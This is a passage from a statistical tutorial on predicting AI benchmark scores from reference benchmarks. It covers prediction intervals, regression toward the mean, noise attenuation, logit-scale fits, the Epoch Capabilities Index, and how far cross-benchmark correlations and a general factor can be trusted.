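where x₀ is the new model's reference score and t is a multiplier from a standard table. For ten models t is 2.306 (in a spreadsheet, T.INV.2T(0.05, 8)). It falls to 2.10 for 20 models and approaches 1.96 for very large panels. The three terms under the square root are three sources of error:

- The 1 is the new model's own departure from the line. Models with the same reference score differ on the target, and K will differ too.
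- 1/n is the uncertainty about the height of the line, here 0.1.
- (x₀ − x̄)² / S_xx is the uncertainty about its tilt, which matters more the further the new model is from the middle of the panel. For K it is 10² / 1,032 = 0.097.

The square root of 1.197 is 1.094, so the interval for coding is 55.6 ± 2.306 × 4.75 × 1.094, or 55.6 ± 12.0. K's coding score should fall between 43.6 and 67.6. For science the interval is 92.8 ± 6.8, from 86.1 to 99.6.

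Despite a correlation of 0.93, the prediction interval for K is two-thirds as wide as the panel's full range of coding scores, which runs from 28 to 64. A buyer could conclude from this interval that K is probably better at coding than models A and B, but could not tell whether it is better than H. The interval would be even wider without the reference score, because the best guess for K would then be the average coding score, 45, give or take 29 points.

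The prediction interval can be wider for real panels of models. Amin's regression of GPQA Diamond scores on SWE-bench Verified scores uses 34 models and has a correlation of 0.72 and a 95% prediction interval of ±16.2 points.

The formula assumes that the dots scatter about equally around a straight line along its whole length, that the residuals are roughly normally distributed, and that the new model comes from the same population as the panel. The last assumption is the hardest to defend when the new model is stronger than any before it. The tilt term widens the interval for such a model, but the added width is right only if the relationship stays linear. At a reference score of 55.5, the top score on Humanity's Last Exam in August 2026, the coding interval grows from ±12.0 to ±14.4. The science line predicts an impossible 101.9% there, and widening the interval doesn't correct that.

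### The narrower interval around the line

Many charts show a shaded band around the fitted line that is much narrower than a prediction interval. It is usually the confidence interval for the line itself, and its formula leaves out the 1:

ŷ ± t · s · √(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / S_xx)

For the average coding score of all models that score 40 on the reference, this gives a range of 55.6 ± 4.9, or 50.7 to 60.4. The interval for K alone is more than twice as wide because K is one model and may score above or below that average.

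The gap between the two intervals widens as more models are included. With 1,000 models and the same scatter, the interval for the line would shrink to about ±0.4 points, while the prediction interval would still be ±9.3, because adding models locates the line more precisely but doesn't reduce the scatter around it. Readers can check which interval a published chart shades by counting the dots outside the band. About one in twenty should fall outside a 95% prediction interval, so a band that misses a large share of the dots is almost certainly an interval for the line.

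### The line does not work backwards

Suppose a developer publishes a coding score of 64 for a model but no reference score. Solving the fitted equation for x gives (64 − 13.3) / 1.058 = 47.9, which overestimates the reference score.

The coding line was chosen to make errors in coding scores small, which on the chart are vertical distances. To predict reference scores, the line has to make the horizontal distances small, and that is a different line. Its slope is

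b′ = r · s_x / s_y = 0.930 × 10.71 / 12.18 = 0.817

reference points per coding point. The correct prediction is 30 + 0.817 × (64 − 45) = 45.5, which is 2.4 points lower than the answer from the rearranged equation.

Multiplying the two slopes makes the standard deviations cancel:

b · b′ = (r · s_y / s_x) · (r · s_x / s_y) = r²

The product of the two slopes would be 1 if the reverse line were the coding line with its axes swapped, which happens only when every dot lies exactly on the line. Here the product is 0.865, so predicting a coding score and then converting it back does not recover the original reference score. Model J scores 47 on the reference, 17 points above the mean. The coding line predicts 63.0 for it, and the reverse line converts 63.0 to 44.7 on the reference, which is only 14.7 points above the mean. Each prediction moves the estimate toward the average, and the two together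 keep 86.5% of the original distance from the mean.

The pull toward the average is correct, because a group of models picked for high coding scores will include some that are unusually good at coding for their general level, like model I, which scores 64 on coding and 43 on the reference. The group's reference scores will therefore be less outstanding than its coding scores. Likewise, a group picked for high reference scores will have less outstanding coding scores.

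With a correlation of 0.93, rearranging the line causes an error of a couple of points. At 0.7, the rearranged line is about twice as steep as it should be (1/0.7² is 2.04), so a model 20 points above the coding average would get an estimate about twice as far above the reference average as the data justify. Refitting the line with the unknown score as y fixes this, and in a spreadsheet it only requires swapping the two columns.

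### Noise in the reference flattens the line

Least squares treats the reference scores as exact, but a benchmark score is only an estimate of what the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. The sampling error makes the slope systematically too shallow rather than averaging out over the panel.

To see why, we can write each measured reference score as x = X + e, where X is the model's true score and e is random noise unrelated to X. We also assume that the target score depends on the true score, so y = α + β · X + u, where u is the model's departure from the line and is unrelated to e. The fitted slope is the covariance of x and y (the average product of their distances from the means) divided by the variance of x (the square of its standard deviation).

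- The noise is unrelated to y, so it adds nothing to the covariance, which stays at β · var(X).
- The noise does add to the spread of the measured scores, so their variance is var(X) + var(e).

Dividing one by the other gives

fitted slope = β · var(X) / (var(X) + var(e))

The fraction is less than 1 whenever the reference scores contain noise. This noise spreads the dots sideways without moving them up or down, so the same rise in target scores covers a wider range of reference scores. Noise in the target scores moves the dots up and down at random, which makes the residuals larger but leaves the slope correct on average.

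The size of the noise depends mainly on the number of questions. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n questions, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model with 30% accuracy:

- 2,500 questions: √(0.3 × 0.7 / 2,500) = 0.0092, or 0.92 points
- 198 questions: √(0.3 × 0.7 / 198) = 0.033, or 3.3 points

Published error margins agree closely with the formula. Scale Labs, which helped create Humanity's Last Exam, reports a top score of 54.80% on its leaderboard for the exam, with a 95% margin of 1.94 points. Multiplying the formula's standard error by 1.96 gives 1.95 points. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* also reports 60.60% ± 3.00 for the top model on HLE-Diamond, and the formula gives a margin of 3.03 for 1,000 questions.

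Noise shrinks the slope more when it is large relative to the real differences between the models. The table shows the fraction of the true slope that remains when the typical score is around 30%.

| Standard deviation of the models' true scores | 2,500 questions | 198 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 4 points | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 2 points | 0.83 | 0.27 |

In the worked example, which has a wide range of models and a 2,500-question reference, the fraction is 0.993. Correcting for it would raise the coding slope from 1.06 to 1.07, a change far smaller than the uncertainty from having only ten models. But with closely matched leading models and a 198-question reference, the fitted slope could be 40% or more too low, which would make the two benchmarks look only weakly related.

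The table probably overstates the effect of this kind of noise, because all the models answer the same questions. If a test happens to contain questions that are easy for every model, all the scores rise together and the slope hardly changes. The line flattens only when luck differs from model to model. However, the formula leaves out other noise, such as differences in setup between models, which can be larger.

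When a benchmark runs each question several times, counting every run as a separate question can make the standard error too small. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 100 tasks in GDP.pdf, a test of reading long professional documents, five times per model. GPT-5.5 scored 21.2% on it. The formula gives a standard error of 1.8 points for 500 attempts and 4.1 points for 100 tasks. The real figure is somewhere between them, because repeats average out the randomness in a model's answers but don't add new questions. It is close to 4.1 if a model tends to pass or fail the same tasks every time.

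The same formula gives a standard error of 2.4 points for a score of 87% on the 198-question science test. The science line typically misses by 2.7 points, so most of that scatter could be noise in the science scores, which even a better reference benchmark could not predict.

Dividing the fitted slope by the fraction corrects it for questions about the underlying relationship, such as how strongly coding ability rises with the ability that the exam measures. The correction is wrong for ordinary prediction, because a new model's reference score will contain the same sort of noise as the panel's scores, and the flatter line already allows for the chance that a high score was partly luck. The exception is a new model whose score is more precise than the panel's. If the panel took a 198-question version of the reference and the new model took a 2,500-question version, the fitted line will be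 too shallow for the new model, and will predict too low a target score if that model is above average.

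## Floors and ceilings: when a straight line is the wrong shape

The science line in the worked example predicts 101.9% for a model that scores 55.5 on the reference. A bigger panel would not fix this, because any sloping straight line eventually goes above 100 at one end and below 0 at the other. Real scores level off near both limits. A model near the ceiling has little room to rise, and Epoch AI points out that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0% at the floor.

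### A line that is straight in logits

A common way to allow for this is to assume that scores on each benchmark follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises. Suppose each model has a single ability, C, and its score on a benchmark, as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the ability at which a model scores 50%. α, the benchmark's steepness, sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

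The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), reverses the logistic function. It is 0 for a score of 50%, 1 for 73%, 2 for 88% and 3 for 95%, and it is −1, −2 and −3 for 27%, 12% and 5%. Taking the logit of a model's reference score x and target score y gives two equations:

- logit(x) = α_x(C − D_x), so C = logit(x)/α_x + D_x
- logit(y) = α_y(C − D_y)

Putting the first expression for C into the second equation gives

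logit(y) = (α_y/α_x) · logit(x) + α_y(D_x − D_y)

This is an exact straight line in logits. Its slope is the ratio of the two steepnesses, and its intercept is positive if the reference is the harder benchmark. C has dropped out, so you can use the line without measuring ability. Recht and colleagues sketched the same argument for image classifiers, using the normal distribution instead of the logistic function. The matching transformation is then the probit, which gives similar results.

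For example, let both steepnesses be 1 and let the reference be harder by 2, so that logit(y) = logit(x) + 2.

| Reference score | Its logit | Plus 2 | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | −0.20 | 45% |
| 30% | −0.85 | 1.15 | 76% |
| 50% | 0 | 2 | 88% |

A straight line through the first two rows rises 31 points on the target for every 20 on the reference, so it predicts 107% for the third model instead of 88%. The slope between raw scores changes from row to row because it equals (α_y/α_x) · y(1 − y)/(x(1 − x)). One more point on the reference goes with 2.8 more points on the target in the first row, 0.87 in the second and 0.42 in the third.

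If the target is instead harder than the reference by 2, reference scores of 10%, 30% and 50% correspond to target scores of only 1.5%, 5.5% and 12%. The target score then rises faster, to 24% at a reference score of 70% and 55% at 90%. A straight line through the first two points predicts 17.5% at a reference score of 90%. Someone watching only the target would see almost no progress for years and then a sudden jump, even if ability had risen at a constant rate.

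### The same bend in real scores

Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a page about its combined index of AI capabilities, lists scores on two mathematics tests of very different difficulty. OTIS Mock AIME is a practice exam for a school mathematics competition, and the other test is the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3. The list has both scores for 33 model releases, if each release counts once, at the highest setting that has both. Seven of them show the pattern:

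| Model | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31% | 2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 3% |
| o3-mini | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 mini | 87% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 27% |

From GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scores rise 52 points on the easier test but only 3 points on FrontierMath. Over the next 33 points on the easier test, FrontierMath scores rise by 24.

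A straight line through all 33 releases has a correlation of 0.83, but it is the wrong shape for the data. The 12 weakest models average 1.1 points above the line, 14 of the 16 in the middle fall below it, and the five strongest average 4.3 points above it. Plotted against reference scores, the residuals form a U. If a straight line were the right shape, they would scatter around zero across the whole range. A target close to its ceiling gives an upside-down U, as the science scores seemed to.

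The bend causes the largest errors when someone extends the line beyond the scores it was fitted to. A line fitted only to the 23 releases that scored below 60% on OTIS Mock AIME predicts that GPT-5 would score 7% on FrontierMath, but it scored 27%. Of the ten stronger releases, nine scored at least a percentage point above the line, and the tenth matched its prediction.

When the scores are converted to logits, with zeros counted as 0.5%, most of the U shape disappears. The three groups now average 0.06 above the line, 0.13 below it and 0.25 above it. The typical residual is 0.57, so gaps this small could easily be chance.

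### When raw scores are good enough

The S-curve is nearly straight in the middle, so a line through raw scores often works well there. If the reference is harder by 1 and both steepnesses are 1, a line drawn between reference scores of 30% and 70% is 3 points too low at 50%, which is less than the typical miss of 4.8 points on the coding test. But extending a line through the points at 30% and 50% to a reference score of 90% gives a prediction of 112%, where the curve gives 96%.

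A straight line fitted to raw scores is therefore good enough if most scores on both benchmarks are between about 20% and 80%, the residuals show no bend, and the new model is within the panel's range or only slightly beyond it. If the two benchmarks have the same difficulty and steepness, their raw scores follow a straight line over the whole range of scores.

The ten invented models from the worked example show how much the choice matters:

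| Reference score | Science, raw line | Science, logit line | Coding, raw line | Coding, logit line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 55.6 | 55.5 |
| 55.5 | 101.9 | 96.2 | 72.0 | 68.3 |
| 70 | 110.4 | 98.1 | 87.3 | 78.8 |

At a reference score of 40, which is inside the panel's range, the two methods agree to within 0.1 points. At 55.5 they differ by almost 4 points on coding, well within the prediction interval of ±14.4. By 70 the difference is more than 8 points, and the raw science line is useless.

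### Fitting the logit line

The fit uses the same least-squares formulas as before, with a few steps around them:

1. Write each score as a fraction, and correct it for guessing and faulty questions.
2. Move any score of exactly 0 or 1 slightly inward, because its logit is infinite.
3. Take the logit of both columns. In a spreadsheet this is LN(p/(1-p)).
4. Fit the line, and calculate the prediction and its interval in logits.
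5. Convert the prediction and both ends of the interval back with 1/(1+EXP(-z)), then undo the corrections from step 1.

Without the corrections, the science fit is logit(y) = 3.00 + 1.09 · logit(x). For model K, which scores 40 on the reference, the 95% prediction interval runs from 88.9% to 95.4%, compared with 86.1% to 99.6% for the raw line. The new interval extends 3.9 points below the prediction and 2.6 above it, since there is less room above, and it cannot exceed 100%.

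Benchmarks scored with Elo ratings have no ceiling, so they don't need the transformation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared seven ways of transforming scores and left Elo ratings untransformed.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) applies single-predictor logit regressions to 54 metrics from agent benchmarks. It reports a median error of 8.1 points on held-out scores, compared with about 12 for its baseline. Each row in the data is a model together with the software that runs it, so some of the error may come from differences in the software.

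The transformation can't straighten every relationship. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) examined image classifiers on data with spurious correlations, where an irrelevant feature, such as the background, tends to appear with the correct label. The relationship between the two accuracies stayed curved on probit axes, but it became straight for datasets without spurious correlations. So the residual plot is worth checking again after the transformation.

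### Scores close to 0 or 100%

Step 2 can change the prediction a lot. Of the 23 weaker releases in the FrontierMath example, seven have a listed score of 0%, which could be anything below 0.5% before rounding. If those zeros are replaced with 0.1%, the limit Epoch AI uses for its index, the logit line predicts 27% for GPT-5. If they are replaced with 0.5%, it predicts 11%, and if the seven models are left out, it predicts 8%. The 27% prediction matches GPT-5's actual score only by luck, since the data give no reason to choose 0.1% over 0.5%.

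Leaving out the zeros also flattens the line, because it removes models for scoring badly on the target and so raises the low end. Selective reporting has the same effect. It is safer to drop models based on their reference scores.

The logit also magnifies noise at the ends of the scale. On a 198-question test, going from 190 right answers to 194 raises the logit by 0.71. A model with 99 right answers would need about 34 more to raise its logit by the same amount. The standard error of a logit is roughly 1/√(n·p(1 − p)), which for 198 questions is 0.14 at a score of 50% and 0.36 at 96%. Ordinary least squares gives models with the noisiest logits as much weight as the rest.

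Someone with statistical software can avoid both problems by using a binomial model to fit the S-curve to the number of questions each AI model got right. A count of zero then needs no adjustment. With only a spreadsheet, the best check is to repeat the fit with two or three different limits. If the prediction changes a lot, the panel contains too little information about that part of the curve.

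### Guessing and faulty questions

The logistic curve runs from 0 to 100%, but many benchmarks have a narrower range. At a reference score of 1%, the science logit line predicts 12%, but a model that guesses on a four-option test gets about 25%. Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower the maximum score, because a model that answers every question correctly would score less than 100%.

One formula corrects for both:

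p′ = (p − g)/(m − g)

Here p is the measured score, g is the score expected from guessing and m is the highest score a perfect model could get. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes this rescaling for its index. For the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI puts the error rate at 43%, so m is 57%. With g at about 0, GPT-5's measured score of 27% rescales to 47%.

Correcting for guessing changes only the units of a raw-score line, so its predictions stay the same. For a logit line, the correction changes the shape of the curve, most of all near the floor and the ceiling. A score of 30% on a four-option test has a logit of −0.85 before the correction. The correction lowers the score to 6.7% and the logit to −2.64, because the model scored only slightly above chance.

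The corrections are also imperfect. A weak model can score below the guessing rate by bad luck, which makes its corrected score negative. The ceiling is an estimate that assumes no model gets credit on a faulty question, so a model that learned the wrong answers from leaked test data could score above m.

### From one reference to many

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used the same logistic equation to put many models and benchmarks on one scale. They estimated every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and steepness together, without choosing a reference benchmark. Their data had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores. This method can compare two models that share no benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks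 they were tested on.

The fit minimizes the squared differences between actual and predicted scores, plus a small penalty for extreme parameter values. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every steepness. To set the scale, Ho and colleagues therefore gave one benchmark, a commonsense reasoning test called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On that scale, GPT-4o has an ability of 1.77 and GPT-5, at its high setting, has an ability of 2.65.

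A logit regression on one reference benchmark is a special case of this model. If the reference has a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1, an AI model's ability is the logit of its reference score. Using many benchmarks makes the estimate of ability less dependent on the quirks of one test, but the result then depends on which benchmarks are in the collection. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

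The predictions fit best for benchmarks with plenty of data. R² averaged 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 for those with more than 25. Most scores on the hardest benchmarks were on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the model probably overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks. As with FrontierMath, scores near zero show that a test is hard but give little idea of how hard.

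The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a regularly updated version of this model. It now covers 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models, up from 39 benchmarks and 147 models in an earlier version. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the current version differs from the original:

- **Fitting.** A Bayesian method replaces least squares. It produces a range of plausible values for each ability and difficulty, and the published index is the average of the range for ability.
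- **Noise.** Scores scatter less near 0 and 100%. If a benchmark's scores typically miss by 10 points around 50%, the model expects misses of about 4.4 points around 95%.
- **Inclusion.** A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after the corrections for guessing and errors. Models that qualify keep their other scores too.
- **Scale.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The numbers are arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

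Epoch AI estimates a difficulty of 145.4 for both WeirdML, which tests machine-learning work on unusual datasets, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Their estimated steepnesses are 0.08 and 0.21. With WeirdML as the reference and ARC-AGI as the target, the logit line therefore has an intercept of 0 and a slope equal to the steepness ratio, 0.21/0.08, or about 2.6. As the index rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

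### Equal score gaps and equal gains in ability

On an S-curve, a 5-point gap in scores can reflect a small difference in ability near the middle and a large one near the top. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with an earlier ECI fit, in which a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 would place a model at 161.6 ± 0.75 on the index, and a score of 95% would place it at 176 ± 4. The uncertainty is about five times as large at 95% because the curve is about five times flatter there. The example assumes equal noise in all scores, although the paper notes that scores near the ends tend to scatter less.

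Epoch AI says that the index is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, replies that the steps are equal only because the model assumes a logistic curve. Under that curve, a move from 27% to 50% counts as one unit, and so does a move from 50% to 73%. A different S-curve would space the same models differently.

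Ho and colleagues' own checks support part of this objection. They replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% and got an almost identical fit, with an R² of 0.868 compared with 0.864. Scores like these cannot show which curve is right. Lewis accepts that the broad ranking of models would hardly change but doubts that every benchmark's curve has the same shape. If the shapes differ, the data support a ranking of the models but not exact distances between them.

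Most of this dispute doesn't matter for predicting scores, because stretching or squeezing the ability scale only changes C, which drops out of the relation between two benchmarks. The two curves still need similar enough shapes for the logits to form a straight line, and within the panel's range the residuals show directly whether they do. Beyond that range, the prediction depends on the assumed curve. The cut-off line and the logistic curve can fit the same panel equally well and still give different scores for the next, stronger model.

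## What a strong correlation shows and what it does not

Scores on most pairs of AI benchmarks are positively correlated, often strongly. Epoch AI calculated the correlation for each pair in a set of benchmarks that all had at least five models in common, and the median was 0.73. It also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (Epoch AI's write-up swaps these two figures in one place, and gives the number of benchmarks as both 15 and 17.)

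These are rank correlations, which you calculate by replacing each score with the model's rank on that benchmark and then computing r as usual. The result is 1 whenever two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, even if the relationship between the scores is curved. Epoch AI chose rank correlations because saturation bends that relationship, so its figures don't show how well a straight line would fit. If the ordinary correlation were also 0.73, a line's typical error would be only about a third smaller than the error from predicting the average score for every model.

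Ilić and Gignac (2024) found the same pattern in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, which compared the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. All 66 pairs of tests were positively correlated, with correlations ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 and averaging 0.73. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They summarize this with a general factor, the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in scores. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in the models' scores. In people, it usually accounts for 40 to 50%, and the average correlation between tests is 0.45 to 0.50.

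Part of the difference comes from the tests. Most of the models' tests were long, so their scores contained little noise, and nine of the 12 used questions from one large exam, MMLU. When Ilić and Gignac looked at only the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. But the general factor also appears with a more varied set of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks and 156 models.

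A large general factor is mostly another way of expressing a high average correlation. A common way to estimate the factor is the first principal component, the weighted sum of standardized scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. If every pair among k benchmarks has the same correlation r, its share of the variation is

(1 + (k − 1) · r) / k

If every pair among five benchmarks has a correlation of 0.8, the first principal component accounts for 84% of the variance in their standardized scores. This large share follows directly from the correlations, so reporting both repeats the same fact and doesn't explain why the scores are correlated.

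### A wider range of models gives a higher correlation

To see how much the range of models matters, suppose the line has a slope of 1 and models typically land 8 points above or below it. The correlation is then

r = √(b² · s_x² / (b² · s_x² + s²))

where b is the slope, s_x is the standard deviation of the reference scores and s is the residual standard deviation.

| Standard deviation of reference scores | Correlation, r | Typical miss from predicting the average | Typical miss from the line |
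|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.93 | 21.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 12.8 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 9.4 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 8.2 | 8 |

The regression line and its typical error are the same in every row. A panel that ranges from small, old models to the newest large ones might resemble the first row, while a panel of current leading models might resemble the third or fourth. The line is much more useful in the first row because the models' scores there differ by far more than the typical error.

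Medical researchers have mistaken the effect of a narrow range for a weak relationship. *Correlation in restricted ranges of data* (Bland and Altman, 2011) discusses a study of 150 diabetic patients in which waist measurement and body mass index had a correlation of 0.85. The researchers split the patients into weight bands, found weak correlations in the middle bands, and concluded that the relationship was weak or missing for those patients. Bland and Altman point out that narrowing the range lowers the correlation in any data of this kind, while the fitted line stays the same apart from random variation.

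The correlation between two AI benchmarks depends partly on how widely the tested models range in ability, and Epoch AI gives two examples. The models measured on METR's Time Horizons, which estimates how long a task AI can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank models so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ much more from those of other tests. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), all the models scored between 90 and 95% on one part of the target test, and that part had relatively low correlations with other benchmarks. When scores are that close together, a low correlation is weak evidence that the skills are unrelated.

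Correlations from two panels with different ranges can still be compared. If the slope and the residual spread are the same in both, a correlation of r in the narrow panel corresponds to

u · r / √(1 + r² · (u² − 1))

in the wide one, where u is the wide panel's standard deviation on the reference divided by the narrow panel's. With r = 0.53 and u = 4, this gives 0.93, as in the table.

### Release date and size as common causes

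Among schoolchildren of different ages, those with bigger feet spell better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Bland and Altman use this example to show how a third variable can produce a correlation between two things that don't affect each other. For AI models, release date can be the third variable, because newer models tend to be trained with more computing power, better data and better methods, all of which can raise scores on many tests at once.

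Suppose that two benchmarks have nothing in common except that scores on both rise by 10 points a year. Each model also scores about 4 points above or below the trend, independently on the two benchmarks. If the models' release dates are spread evenly over three years, the correlation is 0.82. Over one year it is 0.34, and over three months it is 0.03. Despite the strong correlation over three years, a model's score on one benchmark would barely help predict its score on the other among models released in the same quarter.

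Model size is another common cause. It is usually measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In Ilić and Gignac's data, parameter count had a correlation of 0.54 with the general factor, and a rank correlation of 0.62.

To adjust for a common cause, you can fit a line from it to each benchmark and then correlate the two sets of residuals. The result is called a partial correlation. If r_xy is the correlation between the benchmarks and r_xt and r_yt are their correlations with the common cause, it equals

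(r_xy − r_xt · r_yt) / √((1 − r_xt²)(1 − r_yt²))

For example, if two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.80 with each other and each has a correlation of 0.70 with release date, their partial correlation controlling for release date is 0.61.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, made this kind of adjustment for size using the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. Before the adjustment, the average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted an S-curve to predict each task's scores from the logarithm of the number of parameters, and correlated the residuals. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and the correlations between a few pairs of tasks became slightly negative.

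Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in such data appears to be a proxy for model size. The drop in correlations after adjusting for size only partly supports this, because three-quarters of the average correlation remained, and size accounted for between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. But the number of parameters is a crude measure of scale that leaves out the amount of training data, so some of the remaining average correlation of 0.48 could still come from scale. The 19 tasks also belong to one benchmark, and separate benchmarks might behave differently.

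The mix of model sizes in a panel can reverse a correlation. *BenchScope* (2026) compares scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, with scores on MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. The rank correlation was about +0.5 across a wide range of sizes, but −0.64 among 188 selected models and −0.68 among the 111 selected models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters should therefore score better on both tests than one with 7 billion, but of two medium-sized models, the one that is better at MATH should be worse at MuSR.

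### Adjusting for release date

Developers of leading models seldom publish parameter counts, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adjusted for release date instead. The data, from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in July 2026, covered 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The benchmarks included Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, SciCode and four that Zhu calls economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work or test the use of software tools. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the average rank correlation was 0.79.

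Zhu extracted three factors from the scores. The first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, which is the shared variation that the three factors together explain. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in this first factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu then fitted a line predicting each benchmark's scores from release date and repeated the analysis on the residuals. The first factor's share fell to 59.6% but remained large, so the factor reflects more than a shared time trend.

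The estimated fall of 14.9 percentage points is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are compatible with no change and with a fall twice as large. Before the analysis, Zhu set 15 points as the threshold for a substantial fall, and reported that the result narrowly missed it. When the analysis included only one configuration per model, 89 models remained and the fall was 24.1 points.

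The adjustment also removes real progress. Later models are better partly because developers have learned to train them better, and if better training raises science and coding scores together, that improvement is part of what the two tests have in common. The 59.6% therefore describes how scores vary among models after average progress over time is removed, and does not estimate how much of the original factor was "real".

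In the other test, Zhu left out each of the four economic benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from different kinds of information, always for models that were not used in the fit.

| Information used | R² on the economic benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 0.46 |
| Average score on the other 11 benchmarks | 0.77 |
| Three factors from the other 11 benchmarks | 0.81 |

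Other benchmark scores predicted performance much better than date and size did, which is good evidence that benchmarks share more than a trend over time. The three factors also predicted slightly better than a single average, lowering the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where each benchmark's variance is 1. On the eight other benchmarks, they lowered it by an average of 0.048.

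These gains came from ridge regression, a version of linear regression that keeps the slopes small to avoid overfitting. With two methods based on decision trees, the single average predicted better than the three factors, but both methods were less accurate than ridge regression.

A standard rule for choosing the number of factors kept only one, so the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Differences between models that are too small to count as a separate factor can evidently still improve a prediction. A factor's predictions also need to be checked directly, because a large share of the variance does not guarantee accurate ones. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance, but used alone it predicted the economic scores badly, with an R² of 0.11.

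### Does the general factor weaken over time?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) argues that the general factor grew stronger until early 2024 and has since weakened. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. On five benchmarks with complete data for 19 models, the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variation. After Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from each benchmark, the first component still accounted for 77%.

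The average correlation after this adjustment was 0.71. Krakauer compares this with 0.82 before the adjustment, but a 90% share on five benchmarks implies an average of about 0.87. The 0.82 probably comes from a set of eight benchmarks elsewhere in the paper, so the correlation probably fell by more than the comparison suggests.

For the change over time, Krakauer used four benchmarks: MMLU, HumanEval (short programming tasks), and the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH.

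| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer links the fall to 64% to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change. They may even be too few to suggest one, because if four unrelated benchmarks were run on four models, the first component would account for roughly 60% of the variation by chance. By late 2024 the best models were also scoring near the maximum on several of these tests, and the narrower range of scores would have lowered the correlations by itself. When Krakauer added the models one at a time in order of release instead of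 splitting them into periods, the first component's share was still 93% after the last model was added.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the five-benchmark scores and found that 7 of the 10 benchmark pairs were then negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as specialization hidden beneath the general factor, but arithmetic alone almost guarantees a negative average. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the component, so each model's five residuals must add up to about zero, and the average correlation between benchmarks must then be about −1/4.

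The differences between pairs are more informative. The correlation was still positive between MATH and GPQA Diamond (0.59) and between GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53), but it was −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI has also found a second dimension in benchmark scores.

### Several copies of one model

Listing one model at several settings, or a dozen slightly altered versions of the same free model, breaks the assumption that the models in a panel are independent. In *Calculating correlation coefficients with repeated observations*, Bland and Altman (1995) warn about the same problem in medical data with several measurements of each patient.

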